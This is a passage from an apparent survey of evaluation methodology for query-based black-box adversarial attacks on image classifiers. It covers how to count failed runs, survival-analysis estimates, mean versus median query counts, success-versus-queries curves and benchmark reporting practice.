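| Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 2,320 | 2,573 |
| SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 3,970 | 6,155 |

SimBA-DCT moves from first place to last, which agrees with the comparison on shared images in the previous section. The calculation needs only one row of a published table, while a common-subset mean requires per-image results.

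The SimBA-DCT row, however, is calculated as if every failed run used 10,000 queries, and some may have used far fewer. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, the attack is designed to keep its changes small but has no firm limit on their size, so they counted a run as successful only if the final change was smaller than ε. Some failed runs may therefore have fooled the model with too large a change and stopped well before the budget ran out.

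With its usual step size, SimBA-DCT needs roughly 900 queries to reach the maximum length. If every failed run stopped there, the mean over all runs would be about 740 queries, and SimBA-DCT would use about 1,150 queries per success, the fewest of the three attacks. The published figures are therefore consistent with anywhere from about 1,150 to 6,155 queries per success. To give an exact figure, a paper would have to report how many queries the failed runs used.

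An attacker who gives up early on one image can use the remaining queries on others. Queries per success should therefore include the queries that each failed run actually made. Counting each failed run as B queries serves a different purpose. It penalizes an attack for failing to solve an image within the budget, even if the attack stopped early.

### Expected running time and restarts

Researchers who compare optimization algorithms have used queries per success for years under other names. An optimizer searches for the lowest value of a function by trying inputs. Each trial is called a function evaluation and corresponds to a query. The benchmarking platform *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) divides the total number of evaluations from all of an optimizer's runs by the number of successful runs. The result is called the average runtime, or expected running time (ERT).

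The formula comes from an imagined algorithm that starts again whenever it fails. Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. On average, (1 − p)/p failed runs come before the first success, so

expected cost = (mean cost of a successful run) + (1 − p)/p × (mean cost of a failed run).

For attack A, p is 0.4, so there are 1.5 failures per success on average, and the expected total is 250 + 1.5 × 10,000 = 15,250 queries. Attack B averages 1/9 of a failure per success, so its expected total is 2,306 + (1/9) × 10,000 ≈ 3,417 queries. These totals match the figures for queries per success.

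Hansen and colleagues like this measure because it allows a direct comparison between algorithms with very different success rates. But the interpretation assumes that a restart has the same chance of success as any other run. COCO uses about 15 versions of each function, made for example by shifting its lowest point, and treats runs on these versions as repetitions of one problem. A companion paper, *COCO: A Platform for Comparing Continuous Optimizers in a Black-Box Setting* (2016), accepts simulated restarts only where the versions can be regarded as random repetitions.

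Others doubt that even COCO's versions of a function are similar enough. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems By Combining Exploratory Landscape Analysis* (2017) calls it "very questionable" to calculate ERT across different versions and recommends at least five to ten runs on each version. The assumption of similarity is even weaker for adversarial attacks, because photographs differ from one another much more than shifted copies of a function do.

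At one extreme, an attack with a 40% success rate might have a 40% chance of success on every image. Restarting would then eventually solve any image, after an average of 15,250 queries with attack A's figures. At the other extreme, the attack might always solve the same 40% of images, using 250 queries on average, and never solve the rest, however often it is restarted. An experiment with one run per image gives the same table in both cases. Running the attack again on the images where it failed would distinguish the two cases.

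For an attacker who can choose among many images, queries per success is useful in both cases, because after a failure the attacker moves on to the next image. Suya and colleagues study this kind of attacker, who wants as many adversarial examples as possible from a limited number of queries. They show that the attacker can do better than the average by starting with the most promising images. When the goal was to find ten adversarial examples in a pool of 100 ImageNet images, their ordering needed over 70% fewer queries than a random order.

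The number of queries per success also depends on when the attack stops. If attack A stops at 1,000 queries instead of 10,000, it solves the same four inputs, but its queries per success fall from 15,250 to 1,750. Attack B's fall from 3,417 to 1,150, but it solves five inputs instead of nine. Hansen and colleagues consider this dependence a fault if stopping is a trivial detail of the software, and a virtue if the stopping rule is part of the algorithm. They also warn that when a benchmark imposes the budget and less than half of the runs succeed, as with attack A, the result is likely to be too pessimistic at or beyond that budget.

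*Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) points out that the measure is undefined when no run succeeds and unstable when few do. Hansen and colleagues note that four successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none in 15 at the 5% level.

SP1, an older related measure, can be calculated without knowing how long the failed runs lasted, because it assumes that they used as many queries on average as the successful ones. It divides the success-only mean by the success rate, which gives 625 queries for attack A and 2,562 for attack B, so the weaker attack again ranks first. The assumption fits these attacks poorly, because their failed runs usually last until the budget runs out and so use more queries than nearly all the successful ones.

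### Penalties in solver competitions

Programs that solve logic and planning problems often run with a time limit, and researchers usually score them by penalized average runtime (PAR). PAR-k counts each failed run as k times the limit, so PAR-1 is the failure-charged mean, measured in seconds. *ParamILS* uses PAR-10, and *AutoSAT* (2024) uses PAR-2 for logic solvers. *AutoSAT* gives an example with a limit of 100 seconds, in which the solver takes 80 seconds on one problem, would need 120 on a second, and never returns an answer for a third. The score is (80 + 200 + 200) / 3 = 160 seconds, so the second problem, which needed only 20 more seconds, counts the same as the third.

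*Solving Set Optimization Problems by Cardinality Optimization via Weak Constraints* (2016) gives the usual argument for a large penalty, which is that PAR10 takes running time into account but strongly emphasizes solving as many problems as possible. The number ten has no deeper justification. PAR10 equals the mean that an experiment would give with ten times the budget if every failed run still failed and was counted as using the full budget. That is a strong assumption for attacks, since doubling the budget turned many of AutoZOOM's failures into successes.

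The penalty can decide the ranking. On ResNet-50 under the ℓ2 norm, Li and colleagues found that SimBA-DCT solved 87.0% of the images, with a success-only mean of 604 queries, while PPBA solved 84.8%, with a mean of 430. Calculated from those figures, with B = 2,000, the scores are:

| Penalty | SimBA-DCT | PPBA |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 785 | 669 |
| k = 2 | 1,045 | 973 |
| k = 10 | 3,125 | 3,405 |

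PPBA has the better score until k reaches about 3.7, after which SimBA-DCT's slightly higher success rate outweighs its higher query count. When k is very large, the score ranks attacks almost entirely by failure rate.

A reversal like this can happen only when the attack that leads at k = 1 also fails more often, because each increase of 1 in k adds B times the failure rate to the score. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares three methods on 240 problems, with a 300-second limit, and finds the same order for k = 1, 2 and 10. The researchers take this as evidence that the ranking is robust, but a larger penalty could not have changed the order, because the method with the lowest PAR-1 also had the fewest timeouts and the method with the highest had the most.

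The success-only mean, which the paper doesn't use, would have reversed that ranking. The three methods solved 213, 175 and 89 problems, and their average times on those problems, calculated from the PAR-1 scores, were about 23.3, 20.8 and 19.6 seconds.

PAR scores usually treat every kind of failure alike. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (2026) scores a failed run as ten times the limit whether the program ran out of time, ran out of memory or crashed. That makes sense for someone choosing a program to get answers, but less sense for an experimenter comparing search methods, since a lost connection is no evidence about an attack. The same paper drops problems on which every program receives the timeout penalty, because they don't help in choosing between programs. In an attack experiment where each failure counts as B queries, images that no attack solves add B to every attack's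 total, so dropping them would lower all the means without changing their ranking.

PAR scores from different sets of problems aren't comparable either, as *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) notes for PAR10. For systems that choose a solver for each problem, it rescales the score so that 0 matches always choosing the best solver for each problem and 1 matches always using the solver that is best overall.

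### Runs with different budgets

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, can handle censored runs without inventing a value for them. *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization* (Potter, Maxenti and Everett, 2023) describes survival data as a recorded time and a flag for each case. An attack experiment's query counts and success flags have the same form.

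The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard way to estimate a curve from such data. At each query count t where at least one run succeeds, let rₜ be the number of runs still going just before t, and dₜ the number that succeed at t. The estimated share of inputs still unsolved after b queries is the product of (1 − dₜ/rₜ) over every such t up to b. One minus this product is the estimated success rate. A run that stops early is included in rₜ only while it lasts, so it doesn't count as a failure at budgets it didn't reach.

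When all runs share the same budget B, the estimator gives the same answer as the ordinary success-versus-queries curve, because the only runs that end before B are successes. For Attack A, the estimated share of runs that have not succeeded by B is 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 6/10, so the estimated success rate is 40%.

The estimator becomes useful when budgets differ, for example when an experimenter pools two batches of runs or an outage cuts some runs short. Suppose an attack runs on 1,000 images, half with a budget of 1,000 queries and half with 10,000. In each half, the attack succeeds on 300 images within 1,000 queries. In the half with the larger budget, it succeeds on another 125 after more than 1,000 queries and fails on the other 75.

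Counting every unfinished run as a failure at 10,000 queries gives a success rate of 725/1,000, or 72.5%. This is too low because 200 of those runs were stopped at 1,000 queries. Dropping those 200 gives 725/800, or 90.6%, which is too high because it removes only the hard images from the half limited to 1,000 queries and keeps all the easy ones. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − (400/1,000) × (75/200) = 85%, which matches the 425 successes out of 500 in the half with the full budget. It also uses all 1,000 images to estimate the early part of the curve.

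This works only if the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how hard the image was. Random assignment to the two budgets meets that condition, and a network outage probably does too. The condition fails if an experimenter gives extra queries only to runs that seem close to success, and the estimate will then be too high. It may also fail if a service blocks accounts after suspicious queries.

Researchers who train software to predict which solver will be fastest have the same problem. *Run2Survive* (2020) tests ordinary prediction methods with timed-out runs removed, recorded at the time limit, or recorded at ten times the limit. It compares these methods with one based on survival analysis.

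The Kaplan–Meier estimator can't extend the success curve beyond the largest budget in the data. If that budget is 10,000 queries and some runs are still unsolved at that point, the mean number of queries needed with no limit remains unknown. The experimenter can still calculate the mean with every count capped at 10,000, which is the area above the estimated success curve up to that point. When all runs share that budget, this equals the mean with each failed run counted as 10,000 queries.

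## Mean, median or lower quantile: which fits which attacker?

Even with a sound rule for failed runs, query counts are hard to summarize in one number because a run can take anywhere from one query to thousands. In the ten-input example, attack B uses 20,750 queries in its nine successful runs, 20,000 of them in just four runs. Statisticians loosely call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that a few large values make up most of the total.

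### What the mean and the median respond to

The mean depends on the size of every count. If B's slowest success had taken 9,900 queries instead of 8,000, its success-only mean would have risen from 2,306 to 2,517. Its success-only median would have stayed at 250, because the median depends only on the middle of the sorted list. Attack A's success-only median is also 250, but its median over all inputs is more than 10,000, compared with 1,125 for B.

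Guo and colleagues plotted the query counts of their attacks on 1,000 images, found the distributions "highly right skewed", and concluded that the median represents them much better than the mean. SimBA-DCT had a median of 582 queries, compared with the mean of 1,283 given earlier.

The median describes a typical image better than the mean does, but multiplying it by the number of images doesn't give the total cost. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, an attacker would pay about $1,925 for 1,000 images with a mean of 1,283 queries per image. Using the median of 582 would give an estimate of only $873.

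The two figures are most useful together. Suppose we sort the successful runs and split them into a faster half and a slower half. The overall mean is midway between the means of the two halves, and the mean of the faster half must be between 1 and the median. Therefore

mean of the slower half = between (2 × mean − median) and (2 × mean − 1).

For SimBA-DCT, the slower half averaged somewhere between 1,984 and 2,565 queries. Readers can't calculate this when a paper omits the median. The comparison tables in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025), for example, give query counts only as averages.

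Wang and colleagues report both the mean and the median query count for their attack, ADBA. Compared with RayS, an earlier label-only attack, ADBA lowers the mean by 30 to 40% and the median by half. On EfficientNet-B0, one of their six target models, the original ADBA has the lowest median, but the refined version has the lowest mean.

### When the two disagree about the better attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues give both figures for several attacks under the ℓ∞ norm, with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The table shows three of these attacks. DFOd-Diagonal-CMA, from *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, divides the image into tiles and adjusts them with an evolutionary algorithm. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each gradient component. The last column comes from the formula above.

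| Model | Attack | Failure rate | Success-only mean | Success-only median | Mean of the slower half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | DFOd-Diagonal-CMA | 2.3% | 424 | 20 | 828–847 |
| Inception v3 | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 847–941 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 370–393 |
| ResNet-50 | DFOd-Diagonal-CMA | 1.2% | 417 | 20 | 814–833 |
| ResNet-50 | SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 | 219–257 |
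| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 135–145 |
| VGG-16-BN | DFOd-Diagonal-CMA | 0.5% | 211 | 2 | 420–421 |
| VGG-16-BN | SignHunter | 0.3% | 95 | 43 | 147–189 |
| VGG-16-BN | Square Attack | 0.0% | 31 | 1 | 61 |

On Inception v3, DFOd-Diagonal-CMA has a slightly lower median than Square Attack, 20 queries against 24, but more than twice the mean. It also fails more often, so counting each failed run as the full budget widens the gap between the means to 644 queries against 226. Andriushchenko and colleagues copied the DFO figures from the original paper instead of rerunning the attack, so the four-query difference in the median could come from the choice of images, but the difference in the mean is much too large for that to be a likely explanation.

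The choice between median and mean matters more when comparing DFOd-Diagonal-CMA with SignHunter. On VGG-16-BN, DFOd-Diagonal-CMA needs about one-twentieth as many queries as SignHunter by the median (2 against 43), but more than twice as many by the mean (211 against 95). Both comparisons are accurate, because DFOd-Diagonal-CMA fools the model almost immediately on at least half of the images it solves but needs far more queries than SignHunter on the slower half.

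### A lucky first guess

A low median can be due mostly to a good starting point rather than to the search that follows. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 by changing one part of Square Attack at a time. They varied the starting pattern, the shape of each update, and whether all the changed pixels in a colour channel moved in the same direction. Every version had a failure rate of 0.0%, so failed runs don't distort the comparison.

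| Pixels changed in each update | Direction of change | Starting pattern | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Random for each pixel | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered at random | Random for each pixel | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| A square | Random for each pixel | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| A square | Same within each colour channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| A square | Same within each colour channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

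In the version with scattered pixels, starting from vertical stripes instead of a random pattern cut the median by 64%, from 132 queries to 48, while the mean went from 393 to 401. The rise in the mean may be chance, since its standard deviation was 12 in the repeated ℓ2 runs described earlier. But the total number of queries used on all 1,000 images clearly didn't fall along with the median.

The stripes help on images that are already easy to fool. On a hard image, the attack still needs hundreds more queries, and how many depends mainly on the update rule. When the attack kept the stripes but changed squares of pixels instead of scattered ones, the mean fell from 401 queries to 153.

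The choice of statistic can lead a designer to keep the wrong part of an attack. The square version with stripes and random directions has a lower median query count than the version with a random start and uniform directions (15 against 26), but a much higher mean (153 against 91).

Square Attack's median of 1 query on VGG-16-BN is an extreme case. It comes from the stripes alone and gives no information about the images that needed more queries. Here the mean shows that those images weren't very hard either, since the slower half averaged about 61 queries.

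Other attacks with a median of 1 query take far more queries in the slower half of their runs. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya and colleagues assume that the attacker has several models for the same task as the target. The attacker runs a white-box attack on these local models and tries the resulting image on the target, which takes one query. If the image fools the target too, the run ends. Otherwise, a score-based attack starts from that image instead of the original.

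Against an ordinary digit classifier, that single query succeeded on 62.8% of the images, so the median is one query whichever attack handles the rest. The mean over all images was 279 queries with AutoZOOM, where 1.1% of the runs failed, and 892 with NES, where 10.8% failed.

### One image, all images, or any few

The most useful statistic depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who must alter one particular image, without knowing how hard it is to attack, needs to know the chance of success within their query budget, or the budget required for an acceptable chance. In the ten-input example, any budget from 250 to 1,999 queries gives attack B a 50% chance of success, and an 80% chance takes 6,000. The median over all inputs is a budget that gives roughly even odds. A cautious attacker needs a higher quantile, such as the budget that is enough for 90% of inputs.

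Guo and colleagues' targeted experiment shows why the median isn't enough for such an attacker. SimBA-DCT had a median of 4,854 queries, but it still hadn't solved about 2.5% of the images after 60,000. Plain SimBA, which changes individual pixels instead of adding smooth wave patterns, had a higher median of 7,038 but solved every image. Guo and colleagues explain that the smooth patterns lead to faster progress on most images, but may not contain a solution for some. SimBA-DCT is therefore the better choice for an attacker limited to about 5,000 queries, and plain SimBA for one who must succeed on every image.

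The supplement of *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* counts each failed run as 10,000 queries. This doesn't distort the median when most runs succeed. When more than half fail, the median is exactly 10,000, which looks like a measured query count but is only a lower bound. The supplement also has histograms of the query counts, which show the spread that a median leaves out.

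An attacker who wants to succeed on every image in a set has to consider the total number of queries. With a fixed budget per image, that total is the number of images multiplied by the failure-charged mean, and a median cannot replace this mean. Attacks A and B would still succeed on only four and nine of the ten images, respectively.

If an attacker needs only a few successes and doesn't care which images they come from, only the lower tail of the distribution matters, as long as the attacker can find the easy images. An attacker who knew which images were easiest would need 300 queries for three successes with attack B (50 + 100 + 150) and 600 with attack A. B's success-only mean of 2,306 queries would poorly predict that total.

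### Choosing the easy images

Suya, Evans and Tian studied attackers of this last kind in a 2018 poster, *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*. One of their examples is insurance fraud with altered medical images, where each adversarial example earns the attacker money and each query risks detection.

In one experiment, two score-based attacks were run on 500 CIFAR-10 images of cats to make the model classify them as "ship". ZOO, which uses 256 queries per step to estimate the gradient, succeeded on every image and averaged 32,590 queries. Its successor, AutoZOOM, averaged 4,263. For both attacks, the median was below the mean, and a small share of the images accounted for much of the query total.

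AutoZOOM failed on about 180 of the images and used the full 10,000 queries on each. Those failures account for roughly 84% of its queries, while its successful attacks averaged only about 1,040 queries. The comparison with ZOO is also uneven, because both attacks could take 5,000 steps, which allowed ZOO up to 1.28 million queries per image but AutoZOOM only 10,000.

To find easy images, the attacker in the poster ranks the original images by the score that the model gives to "ship" and starts with the highest. To obtain 50 adversarial examples from the 500 images, AutoZOOM needed 3.7% of the queries it needed with images in random order. This was about 1.5 times the lowest possible number of queries, which the researchers calculated by sorting the images after the experiment.

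*Hybrid Batch Attacks* develops this into a two-stage method. The attacker first ranks the images without querying the target, by how many of the local models each altered image fools and how few steps the white-box attack took. The attacker then queries the target once with each altered image. If the attacker needs more successes, the score-based attack starts with the remaining images that came closest to fooling the target, judging by the scores from those single queries.

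The researchers tested the method on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, against a model trained to resist adversarial examples. The table gives the average number of queries needed for each number of successes.

| Adversarial examples wanted | Best possible order | Two-stage order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 24,054 |
| 20 | 20 | 54 | 49,372 |
| 50 | 50 | 218 | 125,327 |
| 100 | 108 | 826 | 251,917 |

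Attacking all 1,000 images took about 1.66 million queries and succeeded on roughly 650, an overall average of 2,532 queries per success. Attacking images in random order took about 2,400 to 2,500 queries per success, so the published average is a good estimate for an attacker who doesn't choose which images to attack. For an attacker who wants ten examples and ranks the images first, it is too high by a factor of more than 1,000.

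The successes that took few queries came almost entirely from the single-query stage, which fooled the model on about 101 of the images. Once those images run out, the number of queries needed rises steeply. In a test on 100 ImageNet images, finding two adversarial examples took 39 queries, but finding five took 18,351, because the attack succeeded on the first query for only about three images. A lower-tail figure should therefore be reported with the size of the pool, since finding ten adversarial examples among 1,000 images is much easier than finding ten among 100.

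Ranking also helps without local models, although the attacker then has to query every image once to get its scores. On the same CIFAR-10 model, finding ten examples took 1,070 queries with ranking, including about 1,000 for the ranking itself, and 25,005 in random order. The scores were much less informative on ImageNet, where finding the first example took 32,490 queries with ranking and 22,178 without, although ranking saved queries when the goal was five or ten examples. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet models are overfitted to natural images, so their scores on unaltered photographs are a poor guide to how hard each one is to attack.

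In their later survey, *SoK*, Suya and colleagues complain that evaluations usually report success rates and query counts while "ignoring how attack success varies across different examples and tasks". They also recommend reporting how long an attack runs on the attacker's own computer. This matters for the two-stage method because its count of 20 queries leaves out the work of attacking 1,000 images on three local models.

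### A precedent in password guessing

Password research had the same difficulty with averages. *The science of guessing* (Bonneau, 2012) analysed almost 70 million Yahoo users' passwords. An older measure, guesswork, was the mean number of guesses needed to find a password when the attacker tries the most popular ones first and never gives up.

Bonneau showed that a few users can make this mean absurdly large. In a leak of 32 million passwords from the website RockYou, more than twenty users (over one in 2²¹) seemed to have random 128-bit strings as passwords. Each of these takes about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average to find, so these users alone raise the mean over all users to at least 2¹²⁷ / 2²¹ = 2¹⁰⁶ guesses, although most of the other passwords are far easier to guess.

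Real attackers give up on such accounts. Bonneau therefore used three measures that describe an attacker who stops early, two from earlier work and one his own. Each has a close counterpart for adversarial attacks.

| Password measure | Definition | Counterpart for query-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
| β-success-rate | Share of accounts broken within β guesses each | Success rate at a budget of β queries |
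| α-work-factor | Fewest guesses per account that break a share α of accounts | Smallest budget that solves a share α of inputs |
| α-guesswork | Mean guesses per account when the attacker stops on success or at the α-work-factor | Failure-charged mean with B set to that budget |

As an example of the first measure, *Online passwords are insecure* (2012), a news report on the study, reports that 1% of passwords can be guessed within ten tries. Ten guesses would also break 1% of accounts if users chose evenly from 1,000 passwords. This agrees with Bonneau's estimate of less than 10 bits of security (2¹⁰ is 1,024) against an attacker who guesses through the login page. For an attacker with a stolen password file, who can make far more guesses, he estimates about 20 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly from about a million passwords.

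Bonneau's 2012 Light Blue Touchpaper blog post, *The science of password guessing*, explains that different values of α represent different attackers. The ten inputs can be used to represent different attackers in the same way.

| Share of inputs to solve (α) | Attack A, budget per input | Attack A, mean queries per input | Attack B, budget per input | Attack B, mean queries per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
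| 20% | 200 | 190 | 100 | 95 |
| 40% | 400 | 340 | 200 | 170 |
| 50% | more than 10,000 | more than 6,100 | 250 | 200 |
| 90% | more than 10,000 | more than 6,100 | 8,000 | 2,875 |

Attack B needs fewer queries in every row, and no row depends on a value made up for a failed run. Lower quantiles also take few queries to measure. An experiment that stops at 250 queries would give the first three of B's rows exactly. With a real sample, though, very low quantiles rest on few images, since 1% of 1,000 images is only ten.

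Dividing the mean per input by α gives the queries per success. For attack B, this is 400 queries at α = 50% and about 3,200 at α = 90%. An attacker who has many similar images and can't tell which are easy should therefore spend at most 250 queries on each. Password attackers do much the same when they try the most popular passwords on every account before trying rarer ones.

Query-based attacks differ from password guessing in several ways. A wrong password guess reveals only that the guess was wrong, so the best strategy is to try passwords in order of popularity, and the same order works for every account. In a query-based attack, the attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, and a change that fools the model on one image may fail on another. Also, every account has a password, but an image may have no adversarial example within ε.

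The largest difference is that Bonneau's measures depend only on the passwords, because he assumes an ideal attacker who knows exactly how popular each password is. He chose this assumption because the results of real cracking attempts depend heavily on the attacker's word list. In one case, a second team used a better list on the same set of passwords and was about a hundred times more efficient than the first. Nobody knows the ideal sequence of queries for fooling an image classifier, so query counts depend on the attack used, just as cracking results depend on the word list. If an attack needs 8,000 queries to solve 90% of the inputs, a better attack might need 80.

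## What does a success-versus-queries curve show, and which budget should be quoted?

A success-versus-queries curve shows the success rate at every query budget from 1 to B. A success rate of 90% at 10,000 queries is one point on this curve.

The experimenter draws a success-versus-queries curve by sorting the query counts of the successful runs and raising the curve by 1/n at each one, where n is the number of attacked inputs. The curve never falls, because an input solved within 100 queries is also solved within 200. Any failed runs keep the curve below 100%.

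For the ten-input example, the two curves have these heights:

| Budget | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 250 | 20% | 50% |
| 500 | 40% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 40% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 90% |

A paper that quoted only the result at 500 queries would report a modest difference, 40% against 50%, and omit that B solves more than twice as many inputs as A at 10,000 queries.

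### Reading the curve

The horizontal axis usually needs a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase in queries takes up the same width. Square Attack's median on ResNet-50 under the ℓ∞ norm is 11 queries, so half of its successes would fall within the first 0.11% of a linear axis running to 10,000. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000, they take up about a quarter of the width. Andriushchenko and colleagues address this by plotting each comparison twice, once for the first 200 queries and once for the full 10,000.

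On a logarithmic query axis, the horizontal distance between two curves represents the ratio of their query counts. Attack A needs twice as many queries as attack B to reach 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% success, so their curves are parallel up to 40%. The area under a curve on this axis no longer corresponds to the failure-charged mean, because the axis stretches small budgets and compresses large ones.

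The curve's height at the first query is the share of inputs on which the attack's first guess succeeds. For Square Attack on VGG-16-BN, this is at least half. If an attack uses 50 queries to estimate a gradient before its first step, its curve will usually start rising later. If the curves for several attacks all start at the same height above zero, the experimenter may have included images that the model misclassifies without any attack.

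The curve's slope shows how much a larger budget helps. Attack B solves five of the ten inputs within 250 queries each and uses 2,000 queries across all ten, or 400 per success. Raising the budget to 2,000 queries per input adds 1,750 queries for each of the five unsolved inputs, or 8,750 in total, for one more success. In general, the number of extra queries is the number of inputs times the area above the curve between the two budgets.

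A flat stretch is harder to interpret because the curve may rise again at a larger budget. Attack B's curve stays at 50% from 250 queries to 1,999 and then climbs to 90%, so it would appear to have reached its maximum to an experimenter who stopped at 1,000. The choice of scale can also make a curve seem to level off. If an attack solves another 10% of inputs each time the budget doubles, its curve is a straight line on a logarithmic query axis but seems to flatten on a linear one.

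### What a table leaves out

A reader can recover most of the usual statistics from one complete curve. The median over all inputs is where the curve reaches 50%, and the success-only median is where it reaches half its final height. With p for the final success rate, the success-only mean is

B − (area under the curve) / p.

For attack B, this is 10,000 − 6,925/0.9, or about 2,306. Readers can get the same kinds of statistics for any smaller budget by ignoring the curve beyond it, provided the attack would have made the same queries under that budget.

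A success-versus-queries curve doesn't show which inputs each attack succeeded on. Two attacks that both reach 40% may have succeeded on the same images or entirely different ones, so a reader can't calculate the mean query count over the images where both succeeded. The curve also doesn't show how many queries the failed runs made, which matters for an attack that stops before using its full query budget.

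Reconstructing a curve from a table is much less reliable. A table would list attack B with a success rate of 90%, a success-only mean of 2,306 and a success-only median of 250. Suppose its last four successes took 300, 300, 9,700 and 9,700 queries instead of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. All three figures would stay the same, but the success rate at 500 queries would rise from 50% to 70%.

A table can sometimes show that two curves cross. Li and colleagues report the area under each curve up to 2,000 queries. Dividing that area by 2,000 gives the average success rate over all budgets up to that point, which on ResNet-50 under the ℓ2 norm is 66.6% for PPBA and 60.7% for SimBA-DCT. But at 2,000 queries SimBA-DCT is ahead, with 87.0% against 84.8%. Since its area is smaller, SimBA-DCT must have trailed PPBA at some lower budgets before overtaking it.

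The same experiments include two attacks with identical success rates at the full budget but different curves. PRBA is a version of PPBA that picks its steps at random instead of learning from earlier ones. On VGG-16, PRBA and SimBA-DCT both succeed on 88.5% of images within 2,000 queries, but PRBA's success rate averaged over all smaller budgets is 66.9%, compared with 63.6% for SimBA-DCT.

### One budget can choose the winner

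When two curves cross, which attack looks better depends on the budget. Guo and colleagues point out such a case between their own two attacks on ResNet-50. SimBA-DCT's success rate rises faster at first, but plain SimBA finishes higher, at 98.6% against 97.8%, a difference of only eight images in 1,000. The two attacks' curves also cross in the targeted test described earlier.

Bandits and SimBA-DCT differ far more. The next table combines two papers' results for untargeted attacks under the ℓ2 norm with ε = 5. The figures at 2,000 queries come from Li and colleagues, and those at 10,000 from Andriushchenko and colleagues.

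| Model | Attack | Success at 2,000 | Success at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits | 55.9% | 90.2% |
| Inception v3 | SimBA-DCT | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 74.7% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 | SimBA-DCT | 87.0% | 87.3% |
| VGG-16 (with batch normalization at 10,000) | Bandits | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| VGG-16 (with batch normalization at 10,000) | SimBA-DCT | 88.5% | 92.1% |

SimBA-DCT has the highest success rate on all three models at 2,000 queries, but at 10,000 queries Bandits leads on two of them, including Inception v3, where its lead is almost 26 percentage points.

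The papers used different images, and the two VGG networks aren't the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues also corrected an error in the Bandits code, which improved its results. But the error can't explain the reversal, because the success rates first published for Bandits at 10,000 queries (84.5% on Inception v3 and 90.3% on ResNet-50) were also higher than SimBA-DCT's. The curves that Andriushchenko and colleagues drew from their own runs have the same pattern, with SimBA-DCT's leveling off while those of Bandits and Square Attack keep rising.

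A large budget can also hide differences between attacks because nearly every run succeeds within it. Under the ℓ∞ norm on Inception v3, Square Attack succeeds on 99.7% of images within 10,000 queries and SignHunter on 99.0%. But at budgets between 100 and 1,000 queries, Square Attack's success rate is more than 10% ahead of every other attack's in the comparison.

Changing the perturbation limit has a similar effect on the curve. When Andriushchenko and colleagues cut the ℓ∞ limit from 12.75 to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, Square Attack's median on ResNet-50 rose from 11 queries to 213, so the middle of the curve moved far to the right. The failure rate at 10,000 queries rose only from 0.0% to 0.3%.

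### How *BlackboxBench* uses curves

*BlackboxBench* contains 16 score-based and 13 decision-based attacks, written as variations on shared code so that differences in the results come from the methods. It tests them on CIFAR-10 and on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, with targeted and untargeted goals under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It reports 988 evaluations of score-based attacks and 630 of decision-based ones, counting each combination of attack, model and setting separately.

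The main results are the success rate and the average and median number of queries for each evaluation. Success-versus-queries curves appear in a separate analysis of one case, untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50.

Almost all the score-based attacks eventually reach a high success rate in this case, so their curves differ mainly in how fast they rise. The four attacks whose curves rise fastest, MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-attack, all use information from surrogate models, which are local models trained for the same task as the target. Among attacks without surrogates, Square Attack is the fastest of those based on random search, and SignHunter stands out among those that estimate gradients.

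The query counts of the first four, like those of Suya and colleagues' two-stage method, exclude the work done on local models. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that training such models also takes a lot of computation, particularly for ImageNet.

AdvFlow, another score-based attack, has a nearly vertical curve, which the benchmark's researchers interpret as a sign that it needs many queries per image. But steepness shows only that most images need a similar number of queries. The position of the rise along the query axis shows how many. For an attack like this, moving the quoted budget from just below the rise to just above it takes the success rate from near zero to near its maximum.

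Another plot in the benchmark shows almost the same information as the success curve, with the axes swapped. For each attack, it sorts the images from easiest to hardest and plots the number of queries each one took. Failed decision-based runs appear at the top, at 10,000 queries. For score-based attacks, images on which the attack could not start count as zero queries. The model probably already misclassified these images, in which case a success curve drawn from the same data would start above zero.

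*BlackboxBench* also plots success against the perturbation limit. At the largest limit, 32/255, NES succeeds on 79% of images and every other score-based attack succeeds on all of them, so success rates at that limit can't be used to rank the others. At 1/255, the best success rate is 31%.

To compare models instead of attacks, the benchmark divides the average query count by the success rate. By this measure, the newer networks ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 are harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 with most methods. But the average and the success rate both depend on the query budget, so the models might rank differently at 1,000 queries. The curves can't show whether they would, because they cover only ResNet-50.

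### The budgets in use

Most of the untargeted ImageNet experiments described so far use the 10,000-query budget from *Prior Convictions*, but Li and colleagues cut it to 2,000 to be more realistic.

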